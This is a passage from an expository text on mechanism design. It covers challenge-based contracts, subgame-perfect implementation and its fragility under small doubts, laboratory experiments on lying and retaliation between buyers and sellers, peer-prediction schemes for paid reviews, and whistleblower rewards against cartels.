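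A small change in the evidence makes the deception impossible. Suppose that when damages are high, the plaintiff has a one in ten chance of finding a second document that exists only in that state. If damages are medium, she can never produce it, so she can't imitate the high state exactly. No single document refutes her claim, but the defendant can challenge it with a bet. For example, the court could pay him 1 if she fails to produce the second document and charge him 10 if she produces it. If damages are high and she submits everything, he loses 0.1 on average. If they are medium, he wins 1 for certain. He therefore accepts the bet only if her claim is false. The mechanism also pays agents a little for each document they submit while a challenge is open, so she has a reason not to hide any.

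Another difficulty is that a refutable lie may still be unlikely to be refuted. If an agent gains 1 from a lie that evidence refutes one time in ten, the fine for a refuted claim would have to be at least 10 to deter the lie. Banerjee and Chen avoid the need for such large fines with a "reflection device", in which each agent forecasts whether a neighbour will refute the state that everyone has reported.

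Suppose damages are medium but both parties report that they are low. The plaintiff earns a small reward for submitting evidence that refutes the report, so she refutes it whenever she finds the first document. The defendant pays a penalty proportional to (*c* − *R*)², where *c* is his forecast and *R* is 1 if she refutes the report and 0 if she doesn't, so his best forecast is 0.6, the probability that she refutes it. If his forecast is above zero, she earns a small reward for everything she submits, even when she has nothing that refutes the report, so she now always submits all her evidence.

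The defendant must also name the state that best describes the plaintiff's evidence. His score is 2*q*(*E*) − Σ*q*(*E*′)², where *q* gives the probabilities implied by the state he names, *E* is the evidence she submits, and the sum covers everything she might submit. If she submits all her evidence, he scores 0.52 on average by naming "medium", 0.44 by naming "high" and −0.2 by naming "low", so he names "medium". The plaintiff pays slightly more than 1 if her report implies different probabilities from his, so she reports "medium" too. The mechanism subtracts the score her report would have earned from his score, so his net score is zero when they agree.

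With these devices, the total payment to or from any agent never has to be much larger than the stakes, however unlikely a refutation is. But keeping it that low requires very small rewards for submitting evidence, forecasting and challenging, and people may not respond to them. Banerjee and Chen say they did not design the mechanism as a practical procedure. The mechanism also requires the designer to know how likely each agent is to find each document in each state, and, given the state, one agent's success must not affect another's chances. Two parties who search the same archive would probably violate this last assumption.

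## Challenges made in turn, and how small doubts undo them

In Ben-Porath and Lipman's rule for the lawsuit, the supplier challenges a false claim because it can predict what the firm will do next. Moore and Repullo's *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (1988) had already used such predictions in mechanisms that don't rely on evidence. Agents move in turn and see every earlier move, which lets a designer implement almost any social choice function, including ones that fail Maskin monotonicity.

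### A buyer, a seller and a counter-offer

A seller has one unit of a good that is worth either 10 or 14 to a buyer and nothing to her. Both know the value, but no court can establish it. They want a contract under which the buyer pays what the good is worth to him.

This plan fails Maskin monotonicity. Suppose the value is 14 but both report 10. The seller cares only about money, so no test allocation exists for her. As in the trading simulation, a test allocation for the buyer would have to give him more than one unit, but only one is available.

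The contract therefore has the parties move in three stages:

1. **Announcement.** The buyer announces 10 or 14. If he announces 14, he buys the good for 14 and the game ends.
2. **Challenge.** If he announces 10, the seller can let him buy the good for 10, or she can challenge.
3. **Counter-offer.** After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and may buy the good for 12. If he buys it, the seller receives the 12 and his fine. If he refuses, they do not trade, the seller also pays 9, and a third party keeps both fines.

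The table shows how each path ends, with the buyer's payoff first and the seller's second.

| | Value is 14 | Value is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer announces 14** | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| **Buyer announces 10, no challenge** | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |
| **Challenge, buyer accepts** | −7, 21 | −11, 21 |
| **Challenge, buyer refuses** | −9, −9 | −9, −9 |

Backward induction solves such a game from the last move. Suppose the value is 14 and the seller has challenged an announcement of 10. The buyer loses the 9 whether or not he accepts the counter-offer, so he accepts it and ends with −7 instead of −9. The seller foresees this and challenges, since challenging yields 21 instead of 10. The buyer foresees the challenge, so he announces 14 and ends with 0 instead of −7.

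If the value is 10, a challenged buyer refuses to buy at 12, since buying would leave him with −11 and refusing leaves him with −9. The seller would lose 9 by challenging, so she lets him buy for 10. The buyer announces 10 and ends with 0, whereas he would lose 4 by announcing 14.

These strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning they are a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game from every point where someone might have to move, even points the players never reach. This rules out empty threats. When the value is 14, the game has another Nash equilibrium, in which the buyer announces 10 and would refuse any counter-offer, and the seller doesn't challenge because she would lose 9. But once challenged, the buyer would do better to accept, so the seller has no reason to believe he would refuse.

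The terms leave some room for error. Any counter-offer between 10 and 14 separates the two values, and at a price of 12, any fine above 2 makes lying unprofitable.

### Why moving in turn helps

The seller's preferences don't depend on the value, but her forecast of the buyer's choice does, so she has a reason to challenge only false announcements. The buyer's choice between buying at 12 and refusing reveals the value, although neither option is better for him than lying and going unchallenged.

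Moore and Repullo's general condition allows for such indirect tests. Suppose the agents report state *r*, the true state is *s*, and the designer wants different outcomes in the two. Maskin monotonicity requires someone's preference between *f*(*r*) and another outcome to change. Moore and Repullo require only a chain of outcomes that starts at *f*(*r*) and ends with a pair *x* and *y*, such that:

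- some agent prefers *x* to *y* in state *r* but *y* to *x* in state *s*; and
- at each earlier link, some agent in state *r* likes the current outcome at least as much as the next one.

In the example, *r* is a value of 10 and *s* is a value of 14. The chain starts with trade at 10. Refusing the counter-offer leads to *x*, and accepting it leads to *y*. The seller prefers trade at 10 to *x*, and the buyer prefers *x* to *y* only if the value is 10.

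Moore and Repullo show that when agents care about at least one divisible private good, such as money, their condition holds under weak assumptions and three stages are enough. The designer can then implement any social choice function if there are three or more agents, but with only two she also needs an outcome bad enough to punish both. Their general mechanisms include integer games, as Maskin's do.

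For agents who value money, they offer a much simpler version. Agent 1 announces his preferences, agent 2 may challenge by announcing different ones, and agent 1 then chooses between two options that the two announcements rank in opposite ways. If nobody challenges, the agents repeat the procedure with the roles reversed. With more than two agents, it is enough for each agent's preferences to be known to one other agent.

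Moving in turn still works only if somebody's preferences change between the states, so it would not help the judge with the firm and the supplier. But the change can be subtle. In Moore and Repullo's example, two partners divide the uncertain returns of a project. Each always wants a larger payment from the other but is more averse to risk when poorer, so a choice between two lotteries can reveal how much a partner has earned.

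The result was a problem for theories of why firms own assets, many of which assume that courts cannot verify what the parties know. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that a contract with a challenge stage could often make such facts verifiable, as Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014) recount in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*.

### What a small error does to the argument

*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) shows that this conclusion depends on common knowledge of the state. Suppose the two values are equally likely and the buyer knows which one holds, but the seller sees only a signal that is wrong 1% of the time. Could the buyer still always tell the truth?

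1. Suppose he does, and the seller expects him to.
2. The seller's signal is 14, but the buyer announces 10. Before the announcement, she was 99 per cent sure that the value was 14.
3. Since she expects an honest announcement, she concludes that her own signal was wrong.
4. She therefore expects the buyer to refuse a counter-offer of 12, which would cost her 9. She doesn't challenge.
5. A buyer who values the good at 14 can foresee this. He announces 10 and gains 4, so he does not always tell the truth.

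Under common knowledge, the argument fails at the third step, because a seller who knows that the value is 14 can only explain an announcement of 10 as a lie. If there is any chance, however small, that her signal is wrong, her trust in the buyer leads her to conclude that it is. Aghion and colleagues also give the buyer a noisy signal, but it is so much more accurate than the seller's that the same reasoning applies.

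How much harm this does depends on what the parties do instead. The example has a mixed equilibrium in which a buyer who values the good at 14 announces 10 about 1.7 per cent of the time, and a seller with a signal of 14 challenges an announcement of 10 about 37 per cent of the time. At these rates, the buyer is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and the seller is indifferent between challenging and not challenging. As the error shrinks, lies become rarer, so the price is almost always right even though the seller lets most lies pass. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that their results on truth-telling don't rule out equilibria of this kind. People in laboratory versions of the game lied far more often than the buyer does in this equilibrium.

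### A challenge that changes the buyer's mind

The buyer's doubts can do more damage. Suppose his signal is also noisy, and the lower one is usually right when the two signals conflict. Aghion and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which the buyer announces the low value whatever his signal, and the seller never challenges.

The same strategies work with a counter-offer of 12. Suppose the buyer's signal is 14 and the seller challenges. The buyer thought this would never happen, and equilibrium theory lets him attribute it to a mistake by a seller whose signal was 10. If errors follow Aghion and colleagues' pattern, with the error parameter at 0.01 and the two values equally likely, he would then be more than 99 per cent sure that the value is 10, so he refuses to pay 12. The seller expects this and doesn't challenge, so the buyer can safely announce 10.

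The same threat is now credible. It was empty before because the buyer knew that the value was 14, so no challenge could persuade him otherwise.

Aghion and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If a plan fails Maskin monotonicity, the strategies that lead to *f*(*r*) in state *r* are also a Nash equilibrium in some state *s* where *f*(*r*) is wrong. A multistage mechanism eliminates this equilibrium only because the equilibrium depends on an empty threat. A suitable pattern of errors, however small, can make the threat credible. The equilibrium then survives even if players must act sensibly after every move, given beliefs that slight mistakes by the others could explain. The theorem covers every mechanism with finitely many stages and messages, and an extension covers many infinite ones.

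Chung and Ely had found a similar weakness in 2003 in mechanisms that rely on agents to avoid weakly dominated messages. A designer who wants protection against all small errors can therefore, once again, implement only plans that satisfy Maskin monotonicity. Mechanisms in which everyone reports at once, such as the finite one described earlier, can already implement those plans, so having agents move in turn no longer lets her implement more.

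### Which doubts are plausible

The theorem establishes only that some small pattern of errors creates a bad equilibrium. Eccles and Wegner (2016), in *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, argue that people usually know their own preferences and are unsure only about other people's. They prove that when errors are limited to other people's preferences, any plan that a two-stage mechanism can implement by having agents move in turn remains implementable if the errors are small.

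In one example, a firm offers a worker a high or a low wage, and the worker accepts or declines. Workers with a good outside option would decline the low wage, and the others would accept it. The plan is to pay each worker the lowest wage he would accept. This plan fails Maskin monotonicity because every worker prefers the high wage and the firm always prefers to pay the low one.

If the worker knows his outside option and the firm is almost sure of it, the firm offers the wage its signal suggests and occasionally loses a worker. If instead the firm knows the worker's prospects better than he does, there is also an equilibrium in which it offers everyone the high wage, because a worker who received an unexpected low offer would conclude that he has good prospects elsewhere and decline.

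Eccles and Wegner find that three-stage mechanisms, like the contract between the buyer and the seller, often remain fragile under their restriction. If the buyer knows the value, a challenge cannot change his mind, so the equilibrium in which he always announces 10 disappears. But truth-telling still breaks down, as the numbered argument shows, and there is another bad equilibrium in which the buyer always announces 14. If he announced 10, the seller would take this unexpected move for a lie and challenge it, whatever her signal. A buyer who values the good at only 10 would lose 9 by being honest, so once he has signed the contract, he prefers to overpay by 4.

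Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, study a similar game and find that noise replaces the truthful equilibrium with one mixed equilibrium and two pure ones. They consider the pure equilibria unlikely in their experiment because these depend on implausible beliefs about unexpected moves. This is a reasonable argument for discounting the mechanism's worst equilibria, but the game with noise still has no truthful equilibrium.

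### Reporting before anyone can react

Backward induction is demanding even when nobody misjudges the value. Suppose the seller knows the value is 14 and hears the buyer announce 10. In theory, a rational buyer would never do this, yet the seller will be afraid to challenge him unless she trusts him to respond rationally to the counter-offer.

*Getting dynamic implementation to work* (Chen, Holden and colleagues, 2023) proposes two-stage Simultaneous Report mechanisms that need less of this trust. The mechanisms fully implement any social choice function under an assumption called initial rationalizability. This means that at the start of the game, each agent expects the others to act rationally, expects them to expect the same, and so on. The assumption does not restrict what an agent believes after a surprise.

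Under one simple rule of this kind, the buyer and the seller write down the value at the same time. If their reports agree, they trade at that price. If the reports differ, the buyer pays a fine of 15 and may buy the good for 12. Buying supports a report of 14, and refusing supports a report of 10. The seller receives the buyer's fine if his choice supports her report, and pays 15 herself if it contradicts her report.

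The buyer accepts the offer of 12 if and only if the value is 14. The seller's payoffs are then as follows.

| True value | Buyer writes | Seller writes 10 | Seller writes 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | −3 | 14 |
| 14 | 10 | 10 | 27 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | −15 |
| 10 | 14 | 15 | 14 |

The seller does best by telling the truth whatever the buyer writes, as long as she expects him to choose sensibly when he gets the offer. The buyer expects her to be honest, so he tells the truth too. A lie would cost him 13 if the value is 14 and 15 if it is 10.

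Suppose again that the buyer knows the value but the seller's signal is wrong one time in a hundred. She has to report before she sees what he wrote, so his report cannot make her doubt her signal. If her signal is 14, reporting it is better than reporting 10 by at least 0.99 × 17 − 0.01 × 25, or about 16.6. If her signal is 10, reporting it is better by at least 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 17, or about 0.8, and a larger fine would widen this margin. The seller therefore reports her signal and the buyer tells the truth. They still disagree one time in a hundred, and both then pay fines for an honest mistake.

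Chen, Holden and colleagues prove that their mechanisms are robust to small amounts of incomplete information about the state. This robustness cannot extend to every kind of small doubt, because the theorem of Aghion and colleagues also applies to two-stage mechanisms. The rule above, for example, requires the buyer to be sure of his own value. If an unexpected disagreement could persuade him that the good was worth only 10, he would refuse the offer, and the parties could settle on always writing 10.

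### Renegotiation

If the buyer refuses the counter-offer, the good goes unused although it is worth at least 10 to him and nothing to the seller. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues have a third party destroy the good. In practice, the buyer and the seller would both gain by trading anyway.

Suppose that after a refusal the buyer and seller would agree on a price of half the good's value. A buyer who values the good at 14 would then gain 7 by refusing and bargaining, but only 2 by buying at 12. He would refuse, so the seller would no longer dare to challenge his lies. The contract can correct for this by lowering the counter-offer to 6. Buying then gains him 8 rather than 7 if he values the good at 14, but 4 rather than 5 if he values it at 10, so he buys only if his value is 14. The version that Aghion and colleagues analyse uses this price, and after a refusal a coin toss decides who gets the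 good, which is also worth 7 or 5 to the buyer.

The fines are harder to protect. After a refusal, the parties owe 18 to a third party, which they could avoid by cancelling the contract. If they can do this and split the gains equally, equal fines offset each other in the bargaining. If the buyer lied about a value of 14 and then refuses, each party ends up with 7. The seller would have received 10 by not challenging, so she lets the lie pass.

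Unequal fines do not solve the problem. Let *D* be the buyer's fine minus the seller's. After bargaining, a buyer who lied about a value of 14 and refused the counter-offer ends with (14 − *D*)/2, so *D* must be at least 14 to make the lie unprofitable. A seller who challenges a true announcement of 10 ends with (10 + *D*)/2 when the buyer refuses, so *D* can be at most 10, or she would gain from the false challenge.

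The simultaneous rule has the same weakness, because it also fines both parties when the buyer's choice contradicts the seller's report. The contract could require the third party's consent to any cancellation, since that party stands to receive the fines. This protects the fines only if neither the buyer nor the seller can make a private deal with the third party.

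## How people use challenges in laboratory experiments

The contract between the buyer and the seller works only if each expects the other to respond sensibly. When people play such games for money, these expectations can fail because players misjudge each other, a challenge makes them angry, or they don't work out what the rules imply. Any of these can lead buyers to lie, so researchers can't identify the cause from the rate of lying alone.

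### Honest buyers who expect a challenge

Aghion and colleagues (2018) tested the contract on 348 students at the University of Melbourne. Each student was a buyer or a seller for 20 rounds and changed partners every round. The good was worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, with equal probability, and in half of the rounds both traders knew its value.

The price was half the buyer's announced value, each fine was 25 units, and the counter-offer was 5 units above the announced value. Ten units were worth one Australian dollar, and the students earned an average of A$51.10 in about an hour and a half.

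The table gives the payoffs, with the buyer's first, when the good is worth 70 and a challenged buyer makes the more profitable choice.

| | No challenge | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer announces 70** | 35, 35 | −25, −25 |
| **Buyer announces 20** | 60, 10 | 20, 50 |

Unlike in the earlier contract, the seller could also challenge an announcement of the high value. She would only lose by doing so, because no sensible buyer would pay 75 for a good worth 70.

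Most of the game went as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93 per cent of lies and only 4 per cent of true announcements of 70. Buyers accepted the counter-offer more than 90 per cent of the time after a lie and always refused it after telling the truth. At these rates, a buyer whose good was worth 70 could expect to earn about 33 by telling the truth and 23 by lying. Yet buyers lied 31 per cent of the time, and about a quarter of the time in the last four rounds.

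Aghion and colleagues attribute many of these lies to fear of an unjustified challenge. In a follow-up with 90 students, they paid buyers for accurate predictions of what sellers would do. The next table compares these predictions with what sellers did and shows what a buyer would earn on average in each case.

| | Truth challenged | Lie challenged | Payoff from truth | Payoff from lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
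| **What buyers expected** | 30.4% | 58.7% | 16.8 | 36.5 |
| **What sellers did** | 9.1% | 85.0% | 29.5 | 26.0 |

Buyers' average prediction implied that lying was more than twice as profitable as telling the truth, but telling the truth was slightly more profitable. Some buyers never discovered their mistake, because a buyer who always lies never sees how sellers respond to honesty. About 27 per cent of buyers lied in all of the last ten rounds, and they told almost two-thirds of all the lies.

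Many honest buyers were just as pessimistic. In 73 per cent of truthful announcements, the buyer's predictions implied that he would earn more by lying. Aghion and colleagues conclude that a preference for honesty, rather than the fines, explained much of the truth-telling. The exact share is uncertain because the correct predictions were close to 0 and 100 per cent, so errors in measuring buyers' predictions would mostly make buyers look more mistaken than they were.

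To test whether fear caused the lies, the experimenters ran sessions with another 82 students in which sellers could not challenge an announcement of 70. In the second half of these sessions, buyers who knew the value lied only 7 per cent of the time. In theory, removing this challenge should have had no effect, because sellers had no reason to make it. A designer can use this simpler version only if the state affects just one party's preferences, or if both parties' preferences always change together.

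Eric Maskin suggested to Aghion and colleagues that parties who write their own contract would discuss how to act under it, which might remove such fears. The students couldn't do this, so the experiment may overstate the problem for partners who negotiate face to face.

### A small doubt about the value

In the other ten rounds, each trader saw a private signal of the value that was wrong 5 or 10 per cent of the time. "Lying" here means announcing 20 after a high signal.

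| | No error | 5% error | 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer lies** | 30.8% | 45.9% | 52.2% |
| **Seller with a high signal challenges "20"** | 93.4% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| **Seller with a low signal challenges "20"** | 4.8% | 20.7% | 18.8% |
| **Buyer with a low signal accepts the counter-offer after announcing 20** | 2.4% | 27.7% | 30.2% |

The buyer's inference from a challenge can explain the last two rows. A buyer with a low signal who is challenged may infer that the seller's signal was high. Both signals are equally reliable, so if they conflict, the good is worth 45 on average, and the counter-offer of 25 looks like a bargain. Because the buyer may accept it, the seller has a reason to challenge an honest announcement of 20.

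The lies are harder to explain. In the mixed equilibrium that Aghion and colleagues calculate for selfish traders, sellers sometimes challenge honest announcements, but buyers with a high signal never lie. To predict lies, Aghion and colleagues have to assume that some buyers refuse counter-offers out of resentment. Sellers still challenged most lies, so lying was still unprofitable. The buyers' expectations changed more. The share who thought a seller would always challenge a lie fell from 42 to 25 per cent, and the share who thought she would never challenge a true announcement of 70 fell from 48 to 36 per cent.

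When sellers could not challenge an announcement of 70, buyers with a 10 per cent error still lied 27 per cent of the time in the second half of the sessions. Uncertainty therefore leads to lies even when honest buyers have no reason to fear a challenge. In further sessions with 82 students, an error of only 1 per cent produced about as many lies as an error of 5 per cent. This differs from the mixed equilibrium of the earlier example, in which lies become rarer as the error shrinks.

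### Buyers who punish a justified challenge

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) found in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* that large fines provoke even buyers who deserve the challenge to retaliate. In their game, the seller first chooses high or low effort. High effort costs her 120 and makes the good worth 260 to the buyer, while low effort costs her 30 and makes it worth 120. The buyer can announce any multiple of 20 from 100 to 300, so he can understate the value slightly. The fines are 250 each, and the counter-offer is again 5 above the announcement. In theory, the seller chooses high effort, the buyer announces 260 and pays 190, and each earns 70.

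In an earlier version of the paper, Fehr and colleagues report 460 trades over ten rounds under these rules. This treatment and its first variants involved 280 Melbourne students. Each started with A$20 that they could lose, and two lost all of it.

Sellers made the high effort 57 per cent of the time. Buyers then understated the value by 60 or less in 54 per cent of cases. Sellers challenged only 26 per cent of these small lies, and when they did, buyers refused 35 of 37 counter-offers. On average, a buyer and seller together earned 7, whereas theory predicts 140 with a challenge stage and 90 without one. In ten later rounds, either trader could drop the mechanism beforehand, and in 65 per cent of pairs at least one did. Those pairs earned 94 on average, while pairs that kept it earned 56.

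A buyer can cheaply take revenge for a challenge by refusing to buy. Suppose he announced 240 for a good worth 260 and the seller challenged him. He loses his fine of 250 whether or not he buys, so refusing to buy at 245 costs him only the 15 he would have gained. His refusal costs the seller 745, because she loses the price of 245 and his fine of 250 and pays 250 herself, so he gives up about 2 cents for every dollar she loses.

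In the game by Aghion and colleagues, the same revenge costs the buyer 60 cents for each dollar the seller loses. They chose these terms to keep anger out of their experiment. Estimates from the data of Fehr and colleagues suggest that buyers would pay between 17 and 46 cents to cost a seller a dollar after a justified challenge. This would explain why buyers usually refused in the experiment by Fehr and colleagues and usually accepted in the one by Aghion and colleagues.

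Revenge is expensive for the seller. She receives 175 if she lets the lie of 240 pass. If she challenges and the buyer refuses, she pays 250, so the challenge costs her 425. It costs the buyer 335, since he loses the 85 he would have gained from the trade and pays 250. She would therefore have to pay $1.27 for each dollar he loses, which people are rarely willing to do.

Unlike the fearful buyers in the other experiment, these traders predicted each other well, so misjudging the other side cannot explain most of this failure. After high effort, 82 per cent of buyers thought a seller was unlikely to challenge an announcement of 240 or would never do so. Of the sellers who faced a small lie after high effort, 72 per cent expected the buyer to refuse a counter-offer.

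A questionnaire also gives more direct evidence of anger. Two weeks before the experiment, the students answered questions about how they respond to hostile acts. After high effort, buyers who scored above the median for revenge were 28.5 percentage points more likely to tell a small lie than the others. They may have lied because they knew they would refuse a counter-offer and expected sellers to anticipate this. After low effort, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

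### Telling anger from fear and confusion

A buyer may refuse a counter-offer because he doesn't understand it. Random mistakes alone cannot explain 35 refusals out of 37, since standard models of such mistakes assume that people choose the more profitable option at least half the time. But a buyer could also systematically misunderstand the rules.

The *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021) describes the best test, a training experiment with 80 students. The instructions explained what each side could gain at every stage, and each student first played six rounds against a computer that always made the selfish choice. The students then played each other in the same game as before, with the same payoffs, so only their understanding should have changed.

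| | Standard instructions | Intense training |
|---|---|---|
| **Small lies after high effort** | 54% | 19% |
| **Small lies challenged after high effort** | 26% | 72% |
| **Counter-offers refused after these challenges** | 35 of 37 | 23 of 42 |
| **Average joint earnings** | 7 | 54.5 |

Training seems to have reduced retaliation, although Fehr and colleagues conclude that it did not. In their own counts, refusals after small lies fell from 95 to 55 per cent. Some of the refusals that looked like anger were probably due to confusion, although the buyers who still lied after training may also have differed from those who lied without it. Anger still better explains refusals after the smallest lies, when refusing cost buyers the least. Trained buyers who had announced 240 refused 15 of 20 counter-offers, which is more than random mistakes would produce. Even after training, pairs earned less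 than the 90 they could have expected without the mechanism.

Another variant, run with 72 students, separates anger from the fear of an unjustified challenge. The experimenters knew the value and blocked every challenge to a true announcement, which a court could not do. Honest buyers therefore had no reason to fear a challenge. In a comparable treatment without this protection, 38 per cent of buyers had overstated the value after high effort, apparently to avoid a challenge. With the protection, this overstatement stopped. But buyers still refused 87 per cent of counter-offers after small lies, about as many as before.

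Confusion is a bigger problem in mechanisms that require longer chains of reasoning. Sefton and Yavaş tested their red and blue game with four and twelve pieces as well as the eight described earlier. With four pieces, theory no longer rules out red, because each piece pays 120 when both players choose red, which is more than the unchanged fine of 90. According to Aghion and colleagues, the four-piece version nevertheless worked better than those with eight and twelve, where theory predicts that everyone chooses blue. Players apparently could not follow the incentives in the longer versions.

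Katok and colleagues also found that people carry out only a few steps of such reasoning, whether players move at once or in turn. Both experiments with buyers and sellers therefore used games that need only two steps of backward induction. The students in Aghion and colleagues' experiment handled the challenge and the counter-offer almost exactly as theory predicts, so confusion about these steps was probably not the main reason they lied.

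### Better rules

If large fines make buyers angry, smaller ones might help. Fehr and colleagues cut the fines from 250 to 80 and lowered the prices by 20 in sessions with 40 students. After high effort, sellers now challenged every small lie, but 41 per cent of buyers announced 100, the lowest possible value, and nearly all of these accepted the counter-offer. Lying this way guaranteed them 75, whereas an honest announcement earned 90 if the seller left it alone and lost 80 if she challenged it. Of the 65 lies of this size, 64 came from buyers who had turned down an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10. The smaller fine thus made a large lie a way to avoid risk. When buyers could drop the mechanism, 64 per cent still did.

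A more successful redesign uses the seller's anger. The buyer and the seller announce the value at the same time, and if they disagree, the seller pays her fine immediately. She then decides whether to challenge. Since she has already lost the fine, a challenge costs her less than before. With the prices and fines above, she would challenge a lie of 240 if she were willing to pay 52 cents to cost the buyer a dollar. Before the redesign, she had to be willing to pay $1.27.

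In the first ten rounds under these rules, buyers told the truth in 75 per cent of trades after high effort (209 of 277), compared with about 37 per cent under the original rules. Sellers challenged 44 of 47 understatements, and buyers refused only 11 of the resulting counter-offers. Fehr and colleagues report high rates of truth-telling and efficiency for the new mechanism. The mechanism was still costly at first, because the two announcements conflicted in 111 of the 277 trades and the seller paid a fine each time.

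The new rules also make a shared lie possible again. Under the old rules, the seller could hear the buyer's announcement before deciding whether to object. Now she has to announce a value herself, and if she expects the buyer to lie, she can avoid a fine by telling the same lie. Fehr and colleagues prove that for some levels of vengefulness, the new mechanism has an equilibrium in which both traders lie, while the old one has only truthful equilibria.

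In Chen and colleagues' 2023 experiments, their Simultaneous Report mechanism performed well whether the traders knew the value or were slightly unsure of it. It also produced more truth-telling and greater efficiency than various other proposed mechanisms, and people were willing to use it when they had a choice.

This is the most encouraging result for a designer who wants to use challenges, but it doesn't show which of two changes helped. The seller reports before she sees the buyer's announcement, so the announcement can't make her doubt her own signal. She also doesn't have to decide whether to accuse someone whose announcement she has just heard, which might make the buyer less angry.

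### Making people state the lie

Many buyers told the truth out of honesty even when they thought lying would earn them more. Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, tested whether a designer can strengthen this honesty through wording alone. They recruited 159 students at Texas A&M University, who earned $13.61 on average for a 40-minute session. Their game has no challenges, and the players don't know each other's type, but they can profit from a shared lie.

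Two workers, each a beginner or an expert, report their skill to an employer, who wants to pay experts more and give them the delicate work. A beginner earns the same whichever report he makes. But if he claims to be an expert, the other worker earns $2 more and a third player, who stands in for the employer, loses $2. Two beginners therefore earn $2 each if both tell the truth and $4 each if both lie.

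Some groups of workers chose between "Option A" and "Option B". Others had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert", with the same payoffs. Under the neutral labels, beginners chose the deceptive option about 80 per cent of the time. This share fell by 45 percentage points when deceiving meant typing a false statement. When workers could also decline to answer, it was 40 points lower than under the original neutral labels.

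The option to decline made lying slightly risky, because a worker who claimed to be an expert could lose money if the other declined. With neutral labels, the option alone reduced deception by only 12 points, which was not statistically significant. The wording had a much larger effect than this change in incentives.

The result supports a challenge scheme that asks each agent to state his own type, since agents who would go along with a shared lie may be less willing to misdescribe themselves. But about a third of beginners typed the lie when they could not decline to answer, although it earned them nothing directly. Kartik and colleagues' rule for the lawsuit assumes that agents slightly prefer honesty, and so tell the truth whenever lying would not change their own payoff. For these beginners, wanting to help a fellow worker, or hoping he would do the same for them, seems to have mattered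 more than honesty.

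## Retaliation, collusion and false accusations

Nash equilibrium rules out only profitable deviations by a single agent, so it offers little protection when agents can make side deals or when one can punish another after the mechanism ends.

In the two-option example, a small side payment can sustain a lie. When both agents report state 1 in state 2, Chen and colleagues' finite mechanism gives agent 2 a reason to stop lying, because he gains half a unit by naming his true type. But suppose agent 1 promises him 1.10 whenever the designer chooses *a* without a challenge. Naming his true type triggers a challenge half the time, so he would lose an average of 0.55 in side payments, more than the half unit he would gain. He keeps lying, and agent 1 ends up with 8.90 instead of the 5 he would get from the truth. If the designer raised the payment in the test from 4 to almost 6, the highest it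 can be, agent 2's silence would cost agent 1 about 2.80, which he would still be willing to pay.

Agent 2 has to trust agent 1 to keep this promise, since no court would enforce it. Some groups can collude without such a promise.

### Agreeing on a lie before seeing the facts

In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2014) study websites that pay customers for reviews. The site cannot try the service itself, so it pays each customer according to how her review compares with those of others. Nobody has to challenge a review, because the site only needs ordinary reviews to make the comparison.

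In their example, a good plumber does good work 90 per cent of the time and a bad one 15 per cent of the time, and four plumbers in five are good. For a customer who gets good work, the probability that another customer will too is 0.87. After bad work, it is 0.39. The site pays $1.54 for a positive review that matches another customer's review, $2.62 for a negative one that matches, and nothing otherwise. If the other customer is honest, the average payments are as follows.

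| | Reports good work | Reports bad work |
|---|---|---|
| **Saw good work** | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| **Saw bad work** | $0.60 | $1.60 |

Honesty pays a dollar more in both cases, so truthful reporting is an equilibrium, and customers earn about $1.41 each on average. But if they all always reported bad work, they would earn $2.62 each, and this is also an equilibrium.

Jurca and Faltings prove that no payment rule can avoid this problem if customers can agree on their reports before they see the work. Write *τ*(1, *n*) for the payment for a positive report when *n* of the other customers report positively, and *τ*(0, *n*) for the payment for a negative one. The proof finds a lie that is stable under any rule:

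1. Honesty can pay after good work only if, for some *n*, *τ*(1, *n*) is greater than *τ*(0, *n*).
2. Let *n* + 1 customers agree always to report positively, and the rest always to report negatively. Each positive reporter sees *n* others do the same, so she has no reason to switch.
3. If the negative reporters don't want to switch either, the agreement is an equilibrium.
4. If they do, move one of them to the positive group and check again. The process ends at an equilibrium, at the latest when everyone reports positively.

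Customers whom a site pays for reports can agree on an equilibrium in which they give fixed reports regardless of their experience, so the site learns nothing. The payments work only when a customer's experience changes her forecast of the other reports, and it doesn't if those reports are fixed. A challenge scheme relies instead on preferences that change with the state, so it can rule out every bad equilibrium as long as the agents cannot make side payments.

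If customers can talk to each other after seeing the work, truthful reporting is no longer even an equilibrium. Suppose a customer knows that *n* others will report positively. To keep her honest, the site would have to pay more for a positive report if she saw good work and more for a negative one if she saw bad work, but it cannot tell which she saw. If customers can also share their earnings, they will send whichever reports bring in the most money overall.

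The site can still make lying unattractive. Even good plumbers sometimes do bad work, so honest reviews will not always agree. In Jurca and Faltings' scheme for four customers, the site pays well for a review only if exactly two of the other three agree with it, and pays a tiny amount if all four agree. The only pure equilibria are then that everyone reports honestly, everyone posts a positive review, or everyone posts a negative one, and the last two pay almost nothing. If one of the four is sure to be honest, honesty is the only equilibrium left for the other three, even if the site doesn't know which one is honest. Jurca and Faltings leave out mixed equilibria, which they consider too complicated for people to play in practice.

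### Rewarding the first to defect

When a group's misconduct leaves evidence, the designer can pay members to report it. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) reviews research on using this approach against cartels. In a 2004 model by Spagnolo, the first member to report receives the fines that the others pay, which can deter collusion completely. In a 2012 experiment by Maria Bigoni and colleagues, amnesty for the first to report led to fewer cartels, but those that survived charged higher prices. Adding a reward led to very high reporting rates and made cartels increasingly unstable.

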